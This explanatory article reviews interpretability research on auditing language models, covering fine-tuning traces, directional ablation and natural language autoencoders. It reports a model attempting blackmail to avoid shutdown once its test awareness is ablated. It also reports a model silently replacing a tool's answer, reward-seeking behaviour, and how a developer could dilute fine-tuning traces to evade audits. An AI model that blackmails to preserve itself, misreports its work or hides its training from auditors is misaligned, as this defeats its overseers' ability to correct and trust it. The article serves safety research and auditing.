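new state = part of h_original along δ + part of h_fine-tuned not along δ

If δ points along the second number, a fine-tuned state of (1, 5) and an original state of (0.5, 3) give a new state of (1, 3), because only the second number is replaced with the original's. If the overfitting account is right, this replacement should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

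The first prediction held in all three small models the team tested. The models predicted the fine-tuning documents less well after the swap, while swaps along 64 randomly chosen activation differences had almost no effect on average. On ordinary text, prediction improved in the Qwen and Llama models but got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B, by about as much as with the random swaps. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that any replacement would disrupt the model. That is plausible, but the results from only two of the three models support this half of the account. All three models had learned false facts, so it is also unclear whether overfitting explains the cat preference.

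### What happens when ordinary text is mixed in

The overfitting account suggests that adding unrelated text to the training data would be an easy remedy, because a constant bias towards one topic would then no longer lower the training loss. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents for each false fact and added ordinary web text in increasing amounts, up to 80,000 samples.

Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary text weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B they fell to the baseline level. With equal amounts of ordinary and fine-tuning text, no investigator had an average score above 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, steered answers resembled the training documents barely more than normal answers did, although a few relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

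The models still learned the false facts, but less thoroughly. The team measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model judges which of two accounts of the world is more likely. Belief in the false facts dropped noticeably in Llama, so part of the weaker trace there may reflect weaker learning. The drop was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so the trace faded faster than the belief did.

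A similar experiment with the harmful-advice organisms matters more for safety. The team mixed ordinary chat data into the training and again got weaker traces, though the investigator with readings still did better than the one with 50 prompts. The models still gave misaligned answers, and how often they did so depended far more on the kind of advice than on the mixing. Two models can therefore misbehave to a similar degree even if the activation differences are much easier to read in one than in the other. A developer who wanted to conceal harmful fine-tuning could weaken the evidence just by adding ordinary text to the training data.

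Broad training leaves even fewer traces. The team compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of the chat training. The only exception was seven Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "under the circumstance", whose significance is hard to judge. Vision-language models adapted to biomedical images, food or satellite pictures fell in between. They yielded almost no relevant words, but steering had a small effect.

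### Whether organisms are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that detection methods, including their own, may work on narrowly trained organisms only because they pick up the overfitting. Researchers use these organisms as stand-ins for models that acquire a fault during broad training, which would probably leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building organisms, provided the model still learns the intended fault.

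The warning also applies to the J-lens results. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the hidden-objective model even on arithmetic, as a constant lean would cause them to. A constant lean explains the deception words in the reward-hacking model less well, because they disappeared on prompts unrelated to coding.

*Narrow finetuning is different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges similar caution but also gives reasons not to dismiss narrow organisms. Some real deployments involve narrow training, since OpenAI lets customers fine-tune and deploy their own versions of its models. Post-training is also much narrower than pretraining. A future model that schemes, deceiving its developers to pursue its own goals, might carry a noticeable sign of this even when it has no occasion to scheme.

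The first reason is the most convincing, because a customer's fine-tuned model is the kind of model the method works on. There is some evidence against the second, because Minder and colleagues could not read any trace of ordinary chat training. Nobody has yet observed whether the third is true. For now, a high detection rate on narrow organisms is best treated as an upper estimate of the rate on realistic models, and a method that also works on mixed organisms deserves more trust.

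By that standard, reading hidden states may not be the best way to compare two models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next words, rather than their intermediate activations. It found significantly more relevant words than the activation-difference method at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data, from 0:1 to 2:1, and its word lists also helped an automated investigator more. Fine-tuning evidently leaves much of its trace in the word scores, even when the text generated from them looks normal.

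### Small doses of bad medical advice

An exploratory study posted on LessWrong tested how little harmful data, mixed with good data, it takes to change a model's hidden states. It used two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. Its author trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on medical advice in which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the examples were bad. Another adapter, trained only on good advice, served as the reference.

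The author measured "drift" with cosine distance. For two activations on the same prompt, taken at layer 12, this is

drift = 1 − cos(angle between the two activations)

Drift is zero when the activations of the fine-tuned model and its original point in the same direction. When 5% of the training advice was bad, drift was 28% of what it was when all the advice was bad. At 10% bad advice, it was 45%. Language models that judged the answers to a broad set of open-ended questions flagged a meaningful share only when all the advice was bad. An automated search found more revealing questions, which lowered this threshold to 50% bad advice. The questions that worked best offered a choice between specific options, raised the stakes or gave the model an excuse to relax its standards.

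The study used very little computing power, and its author describes the conclusions as exploratory and in need of replication with other models and other kinds of bad data. The comparison between the two measures is also rough, because drift rises continuously from zero, while a judge flags an answer only if it is bad enough. Drift would therefore tend to register first even if behaviour were changing at the same rate. The percentages also depend on the scale. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28% of the full distance corresponds to about 53% of the full angle.

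Better questions halved the dose at which the judges detected anything, so part of the gap came from weak output tests. An existing set of deception questions by Betley and colleagues revealed more misalignment in the 8B model than the optimised questions did. A more direct test would be to ask the 5% model several thousand medical questions and count the bad answers. If, say, 3% were bad, anyone who sampled enough outputs could see the tendency.

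### Change and harm

Drift alone shows that training changed something, but not what. A model trained on better medical advice would presumably drift from the reference too. The reference was also trained on medical advice, so the topic of medicine can't be the whole explanation. But two models trained on different batches of good advice would also differ in their activations. An auditor would need to know the distance between two such models, as a baseline for the 28%, before treating a given amount of drift as a warning.

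The averaged difference is more informative than the distance because researchers can turn its direction into words. These words mostly name a subject, though. For the model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which a cautious adviser would also use. Only the steered text suggested recklessness. When asked for a joke about a barista, the steered model produced a sales pitch that began by proposing to triple the risk. This doesn't establish how the model behaves without steering, but it gives an auditor a specific behaviour to test for.

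The strength of a trace also does not indicate how dangerous a model is. The method worked on harmless models too, including ones that hide the word "leaf" in a guessing game and ones that recommend frozen butter in cake batter. When the training data were mixed, the trace of harmful advice faded but the misbehaviour remained. The method is therefore better suited to finding out what a model was fine-tuned on than to deciding whether it is safe. It can help an auditor decide where to look, which is useful when the training data are unavailable. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, note that fine-tuning datasets often are not public or are too large to work through.

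### The need for both sets of weights

An auditor needs the weights of both versions of the model to subtract activations, because this involves running each version and recording its hidden states. A developer has both sets of weights for its own models, as does anyone examining a modified copy of an open model if they know which model it came from. A user or outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model has neither set. *Diff Mining* has a similar limitation because it needs word scores from both models.

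The comparison can also work with a version older than the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated their analysis on five false facts in two model families, subtracting the pretrained model from the fine-tuned chat model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The traces were weaker, but the investigator's grades did not change significantly. So an auditor without the exact starting point may still be able to use an older public version, at least when the last stage of training was narrow. If a model acquired a fault during pretraining, there is no earlier version to subtract.

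## Removing an internal representation to see what behaviour appears

Word lists and activation differences can identify a representation, but they do not show whether the model uses it. Directional ablation can test this by removing the representation. For instance, if a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, removing that recognition should make it behave worse.

### How directional ablation works

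The researcher chooses a direction *v*, scales it to length 1, and subtracts the part of each activation *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v is the reading along the direction. For the activation (3, 2) and the direction (0, 1), the reading is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0, 1) from (3, 2) leaves (3, 0), so the reading falls to zero and the first number stays the same.

When directions overlap, as they do in real models, removing one concept can also change another. Suppose the researcher wants to remove the concept in the second number, but the best direction available is (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 3.4, and the subtraction leaves (0.96, −0.72). In the earlier two-number model, the first number was the score for "yes", so this edit would also cut that score from 3 to 0.96. A change in behaviour after an ablation can therefore come from a neighbouring concept that the researcher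 didn't mean to change.

Researchers usually repeat the subtraction at many layers and positions, because a later layer can write the concept back. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests this happens. Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's vector into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder, then injected only the remainder into Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model still occasionally reported the concept, but those reports almost stopped when the team held the concept's J-lens readings at their ordinary values in every layer. Later layers had apparently been rebuilding the J-lens part from the remainder.

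Any edit disturbs the model, so researchers need a control. Gurnee and colleagues had a good one in another experiment, in which they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted it and asked for them. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and asked it for a progress report. A grading model scored each report from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked for reflections during the test.

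The team then removed the directions for 176 words to do with ethics and reflection. This undid most of the benefit of the training, raising the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. The result was less clear on a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. The trained model's deception score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's increase may have had nothing to do with the training.

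### A blackmail scenario with the suspicion removed

Gurnee and colleagues also used ablation to test whether evaluation awareness affects how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves. In their scenario, taken from earlier safety research, the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission it that day.

The J-lens produced revealing lists of words before the model had written anything. As the model read about the affair, the words included "leverage", "compromise", "scandal" and the fragment "black". When it read that the assistant would be decommissioned, they included "threat", "survival", "self" and "preservation". At the last position before the model's turn, the list contained "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

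The researchers interpret these lists as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion. That may be right, but a model that only understood the plot would probably represent "leverage" and "threat" too. On its own, this readout is poor evidence of what the model would do, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs.

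The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional". The team wanted to test whether the suspicion behind these words was keeping the model from blackmail, so they needed a set of directions to remove. They collected the words that appeared in the J-lens's top 20 at any layer and position across six versions of the scenario, then kept those that unambiguously expressed recognition that the situation was artificial. The final set had 28 tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock", "testing" and fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu".

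The researchers removed the corresponding directions at every position throughout the workspace layers. For each version, they then compared 30 runs with the ablation to 30 runs without it.

| Outcome over six prompts | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

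Without the ablation, the model typically began its reasoning by identifying the situation as a test of its ethics, and then declined to act. With the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only viable option.

The model still declined to blackmail in 167 of the 180 ablated runs. In most of these it gave ethical reasons, for example that blackmail is wrong in any situation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore conclude that evaluation awareness is one cause of the good behaviour in this scenario, but not the only one. They also regard the 13 blackmail attempts as a misaligned tendency that did not appear in the model's ordinary outputs.

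### How certain the increase is

Gurnee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates, so the ones here are rough estimates from the counts. If all 180 ablated runs were independent, the 95% interval for the blackmail rate would be about 4% to 12%. The zero in the ordinary runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If the ablation had no effect, a split as uneven as 13 to 0 would occur about once in 5,000 experiments.

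The runs are not independent, though, because 30 of them share each prompt. If one version of the emails happens to make blackmail look easy, all 30 of its runs are more likely to contain an attempt. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per prompt − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs that share a prompt. If it were only 0.1, the 180 runs would carry as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 18%. The totals in the table are not enough to calculate ρ. In the extreme case, all 13 attempts would come from a single prompt, and the rate for that prompt would be 43%.

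A more cautious test counts each prompt once and checks only whether its blackmail rate went up. Even if the rate rose on all six prompts, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. We can therefore be fairly confident that the ablation led to some blackmail on these prompts, but the 7% figure is imprecise. All six prompts are also versions of one scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how the same edit would affect other kinds of misbehaviour.

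### What else the edit may have done

The blackmail experiment compared the model only with and without the ablation. The researchers did not test the effect of removing random directions, although when they studied how the model describes its own experience, they compared ablation with other disturbances of the same size at the same layers and positions. Without a similar control here, it's hard to rule out that any sufficiently large disturbance would sometimes weaken the model's restraint. The example transcripts are evidence against this, because the ablated model reasons coherently and treats the threat as real, as one would expect if the ablation had removed its suspicion and little else.

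The blackmail test therefore lacks an experiment with matched random directions, but a study of a much smaller model included random directions. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) examined Minerva-7B-Instruct, an open model trained mainly on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they built a falsehood into a question in five different ways, which gave 125 prompts. The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of them, and on 25 of those 29 the J-lens still listed the true answer among its top 10 words in at least one workspace layer.

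The model was most easily misled when a question presupposed the falsehood but asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It accepted 18 of 25 such falsehoods, but only one to four of the same 25 when the prompt stated them openly.

Davide and Collovà then removed one direction at a time on the 25 prompts where the true answer was present internally but absent from the output. They tried four kinds of direction.

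| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers made worse | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false answer | 11 of 25 | 3 | 22 |
| A random direction | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | Not assessed | 3 |
| The true answer | 0 | Not assessed | 12 |

Of the remaining 11 answers in the first arm, 5 were partly corrected and 6 were no better than before. Two people judged the first two arms without knowing which was which, and they agreed on whether the edit had corrected the answer in 84% of first-arm cases. The zeros in the last two arms come from an automatic check, and they are probably reliable because the check tends to count too many corrections. A difference of 11 to 0 between the first two arms has a p-value of about 0.001. The finding applies mainly to falsehoods that a question takes for granted, because 18 of the 25 prompts use that kind of question.

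None of the three controls quite matches the main edit. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it barely disturbs the model. Removing the unrelated word's direction changed even fewer answers. Removing the true answer's direction changed more, but it also interferes with the answer that would count as a correction. A better control would remove as much of the activation as the main edit does without affecting the true answer.

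Even so, general damage is unlikely to explain 11 correct answers, because there are far more ways to get a question wrong than right. But general damage could conceivably make a model less restrained, so the blackmail test needs a random control more than the Minerva study did.

### Losing the word or losing the thought

Removing a word's direction may stop the model from writing the word without removing the idea behind it. Davide and Collovà took 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly and removed the direction of the correct answer. The model stopped giving that answer on 99 of them, while removing a random direction had this effect on only 3. The model usually still built the right sentence and failed only at the name. For example, it wrote that the painter of the Mona Lisa was "an Italian artist named Italian painter" instead of naming Leonardo, so it had lost access to the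 name but still had other information about the artist.

The fall in spoken awareness from 71% to 3% could have a similar cause. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens that a model would use to say that a scenario is artificial, and J-lens directions are tied to the words a model may say. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore still have been suspicious but less able to say so. This could also affect its actions, because the model reasons in writing before it acts. If it can't write that the scenario is fictional, it may go on to reason as if the scenario were real.

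There is some evidence against this explanation. The 28 tokens included "testing" but not "test", so the ablated model still had an obvious word for expressing suspicion. But the direction for "test" probably overlaps with the one for "testing". Another arm of the experiment could block the same 28 tokens in the output and leave the hidden states alone. If this produced as much blackmail as the ablation did, the missing words would be enough to explain the result.

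The distinction matters a lot for a claim about unspoken awareness, which doesn't depend on the model writing anything down. It matters less if the question is only whether the model would blackmail someone when it doesn't mention a test in its reasoning.

### States that no prompt can produce

The main objection to such experiments is that the edit may create an activation that no text would ever produce. The blackmail would then occur only in the edited model, and would be weak evidence about the Sonnet 4.5 that people use.

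Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, state the objection mathematically for steering with an added vector. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so there are finitely many prompts. At a given layer, these prompts can produce only finitely many activations, which are scattered points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation to a new position, which another prompt could reproduce only if it happened to coincide exactly with one of the other points.

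The proof that this almost never happens has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, consider the squared distance between the steered activation from one and the natural activation from the other. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero.
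3. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility.

The result holds for random vectors and for vectors made by subtracting average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

The theorems cover adding a fixed vector. They don't directly apply to directional ablation, which subtracts a different amount from each activation, but the same intuition holds. An ablated activation has a component of exactly zero along the chosen direction, which an ordinary prompt would be very unlikely to produce.

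Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. For each activation, they tried every token in the vocabulary to see whether any would reproduce it. This recovered the original prompt from natural activations every time, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for all models and prompts. They conclude that seeing a behaviour under steering is not evidence that a user could produce it by prompting.

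### How much the objection rules out

An exact match is a very strict standard. Adding a millionth to one number in an activation would generally produce a state that no prompt can reach, but we wouldn't expect that change to make a harmless model attempt blackmail. An unreachable state can still be close enough to natural ones that later layers process it in much the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. They found that the prompt whose activation was nearest to the steered one was usually the original prompt, though the distance between the two activations was well above zero.

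When removing a representation, it is useful to check whether the edit stays within the range of values the model normally produces. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place every intervention on a scale of doses. They studied four open models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. A dose of +1 leaves such a neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which carries no information about the answer.

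Other components responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and +1, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of doses in between fairly well. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. This suggests that edits within the natural range can be informative even when the exact state is new to the model, and that stronger edits are harder to interpret.

The blackmail test could use the same idea. Instead of removing the reading along an awareness direction entirely, researchers could set it to *c*, its typical value in real use:

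h′ = h − (h · v − c)v

With *c* = 0.5, this turns (3, 2) into (3, 0.5) rather than (3, 0).

The typical value may not be zero. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues define an awareness score for Claude Opus 4.6. They take the average log-probability that the J-lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtract the average for a hundred unrelated words. The score agreed reasonably well with a verbalizer's judgements of unspoken awareness (AUC 0.853). In real conversations and coding sessions inside Anthropic, it centred near 1. The highest-scoring tests, which included a blackmail evaluation, scored two to three units higher. So the model seems to carry a little of this signal even in normal use, and removing it completely may go further than any realistic prompt would.

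Realistic prompts also offer the most direct reply to the objection. The same appendix covers 11 sets of test prompts that researchers rewrote to read more like real use, without changing the underlying task. The rewriting lowered the awareness score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. If a rewritten blackmail scenario lowered the score and also led to blackmail in the unedited model, nobody could attribute the behaviour to a state the model cannot reach without editing, and the ablation result would have correctly predicted it.

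Until someone runs that experiment, the ablation supports only the narrow causal claim that something along these directions helps stop Sonnet 4.5 from attempting blackmail on these prompts. An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar result. According to Mishra and colleagues, steering that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude 4.5 increased unsafe behaviour, which reached 8% in one trial. But this experiment also edited activations, so the same objection applies.

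### Incomplete removal

An ablation may also remove too little. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) explains why the method is so erratic when applied after the last layer, where it barely affects some models and makes the text of others collapse into repetition. An edit at that point amounts to adding a fixed set of increases and decreases to the word scores, and the size of the adjustment depends on the cosine of the angle between the activation and the chosen direction.

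Last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction, far from zero. If the direction a researcher removes to erase a concept overlaps with this shared direction, the edit will strongly affect unrelated text and remove less of the concept.

The two-number model illustrates both problems. Suppose that ordinary activations are near (10, 0) and that the concept, when present, raises the second number to 2. The researcher removes the direction (0.6, 0.8). This changes the ordinary activation (10, 0) to (6.4, −4.8), which is a large change to a state that didn't contain the concept. It changes (10, 2) to (5.44, −4.08). The two states were 2 apart before the edit and are still 1.2 apart afterwards, so a later computation could still depend on whether the concept was present.

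The blackmail test edited intermediate layers, where this exact account doesn't apply, but the edit may have been incomplete for another reason. When Gurnee and colleagues broke down the vectors for a range of concepts, the J-lens directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of each vector's variance. That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The rest may still affect behaviour in other ways, and editing the J-lens directions leaves much of it in place. Some of the 167 refusals could therefore come from suspicion that remained after the edit. If so, removing it completely would have produced more than 13 blackmail attempts.

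### Apparent self-repair

Ablating a component can also make it look less important than it was, because other components may change in a way that partly makes up for the loss. Researchers have often noticed this effect, which they call self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from components that were already working against the deleted one. They measured how each component's contribution to the verdict depends on the dose λ:

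contribution = own part + γ × λ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes against the main signal in proportion to that signal's strength. Suppose the component's own part is 1 and γ is −3. With the main signal at full strength (λ = 1), the component contributes −2 and opposes the verdict. With the signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes +1. The researcher has only taken away what the component was responding to, but it looks as though the component has switched on to repair the damage.

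Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 fitted this pattern with a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These proportions partly reflect how the researchers chose the components. True-or-false verdicts in models with 7 to 9 billion weights are also very different from evaluation awareness in Claude.

If awareness of being tested also has counterweights, the blackmail test would understate its influence. A counterweight would push slightly towards blackmail while that awareness is present. Removing the awareness would also remove this push, so blackmail attempts would rise by less than they would without a counterweight. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation, because the edit may have been incomplete or a counterweight may have offset its effect.

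### When awareness makes test results worse

The blackmail test fits the common assumption that models behave better when they know someone is testing them, but OpenAI reports a counterexample in a post on how it measures alignment. It compared how often its models respected warnings in real use and in similar test cases. Models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test they may be in, respected warnings more often in real use than in the test cases, which OpenAI describes as somewhat surprising. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

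OpenAI says its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test is measuring help explain the gap. A model that thinks the test is about honesty or restraint may be especially careful. In an obviously artificial task, the same model may treat a warning as just an obstacle to get past and ignore it, even though it would respect the warning in real work. Evaluation awareness could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test.

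OpenAI's summary includes no figures, and production and test cases may differ in ways other than whether the model suspects a test. Ablation could help show whether that suspicion causes the gap in behaviour. Researchers could take a model that ignores warnings in tests and remove the directions that represent its awareness of being tested, with a matched random edit as the control. If awareness causes the gap, the model should respect more warnings after the edit, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after a similar one.

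## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers need some idea of what a representation is before they can remove it. The tools described so far give them a list of words or a single score. A list can be ambiguous. If it contains "Russian", "native" and "user", the user may be asking about native Russian plants, or the model may have inferred that the user is a native Russian speaker. A score is less ambiguous because researchers choose in advance what it measures, but it can't reveal anything they didn't think to look for.

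A verbalizer is a language model, so it can distinguish the two readings by writing "the user's first language is probably Russian". But it can also write fluent sentences that are false.

### Asking questions about an activation

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a verbalizer to answer questions about a target model's activations. No existing dataset paired activations with correct descriptions, so they made one by giving the target instructions. For example, they put "Imagine you are a pirate" before "What color is the sky?" and recorded the activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the target's reply, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then fine-tuned a copy of the target, which they call the decoder, to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

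The researchers often withheld the instruction's activations from the decoder, because it could otherwise have learned just to read off the word "pirate". The decoder still received the activations of the question about the sky, which carry some information about the pirate because attention copies it forward from the instruction.

In one test, the target secretly played one of 25 famous people or fictional characters, none of whom had appeared in the decoder's training. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, but its accuracy in identifying the persona was 10.8 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which received the full conversation.

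This approach needs training examples with known answers, which mostly limits it to situations that researchers can create by instructing the model. A question can also suggest an answer, so a decoder asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may answer yes because of the wording.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with both the questions and the known answers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed version is English text. It consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and each round of training has four steps:

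1. The target processes some text, and the program records an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in this prompt, the program inserts *h* in place of a token's usual list of numbers. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads these passages, without access to *h* or the original text, and outputs its estimate ĥ.
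4. The program computes the squared distance between *h* and ĥ, then adjusts both models to make it smaller.

The reconstructor learns by regression to bring its estimate closer to *h*. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

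FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Suppose the two activations (3, 0) and (3, 2) are equally common. Their mean is (3, 1), and guessing the mean every time gives a squared error of 1. If the reconstructor instead estimates (3, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), the error is 0.25, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

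Training doesn't work well when it starts from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation as input and writes nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and summarise what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They first fine-tuned the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these summaries. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

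### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

Suppose the activation (3, 2) means the model represents the user as an expert, and (3, 0) means it represents the user as a beginner. A verbalizer could write "beginner" for (3, 2) and "expert" for (3, 0). The reconstructor would learn the swapped labels and rebuild both activations perfectly, giving an FVE of 1 even though both descriptions were false.

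Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their critique on this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

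The verbalizer's output therefore stays meaningful mainly because of the summaries and the penalty. They also introduce a bias, because Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the input text alone. The verbalizer starts out describing texts, with no examples of a model computing something that a reader of the text wouldn't guess.

The researchers tested for hidden codes. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on quirks of wording. But this test could not detect a swapped code like the one above, since a paraphrase of a false description is still false. A more reassuring result is that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the reverse was often true for individual texts.

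A verbalizer's explanations often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage didn't mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

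These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but there is no comparable way to score claims about the model's reasoning. Repetition may also be less useful for claims about reasoning, because a verbalizer that drew the same wrong inference at ten positions in a row would look reliable.

### Russian replies to English prompts

The most convincing use of an NLA was to investigate why early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause this, because the NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at earlier positions, which the word could not have affected. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

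Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They counted how often each language's name occurred in the descriptions. The name of the language the model eventually used appeared consistently, long before the first word in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

According to the descriptions, the model had fixed on the idea that the user was "really" a speaker of the other language. The team thought one possible cause was faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would be rewarded for working out the prompt's original language from slight traces in the English. The team searched the training data and found such examples.

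The faulty data exist whether or not any single description was accurate, so this finding doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer. Retraining the model without the faulty data would show whether they caused the switching.

### Checks with other tools

The descriptions also suggested why Opus 4.6 had replaced a tool's wrong answer without telling the user. The correct answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The descriptions indicated that the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to a particular output, supported this account. Both numbers influenced the final answer, but the earlier 491 influenced it more. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to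 deceive, though the graph does not test this interpretation.

In another experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the verbalizer's descriptions to say that the formula penalised even numbers, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the activation at one position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. They take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured the model's belief about the reward.

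Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They seem to be right, because the vector might have worked equally well if the original description had been made up. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can add a chosen meaning to an activation than that the verbalizer can describe what an activation already means. The effect was also fragile and apparently did not replicate on the public version of the model.

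### Unspoken awareness in the Opus 4.6 audit

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness that the model never put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a long transcript is impractical. They instead picked 50 random positions in the model's responses. A grading model judged whether each description treated the situation as a test, and one positive was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for awareness in the model's own text.

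Based on the descriptions, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged for suspicion of a test in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

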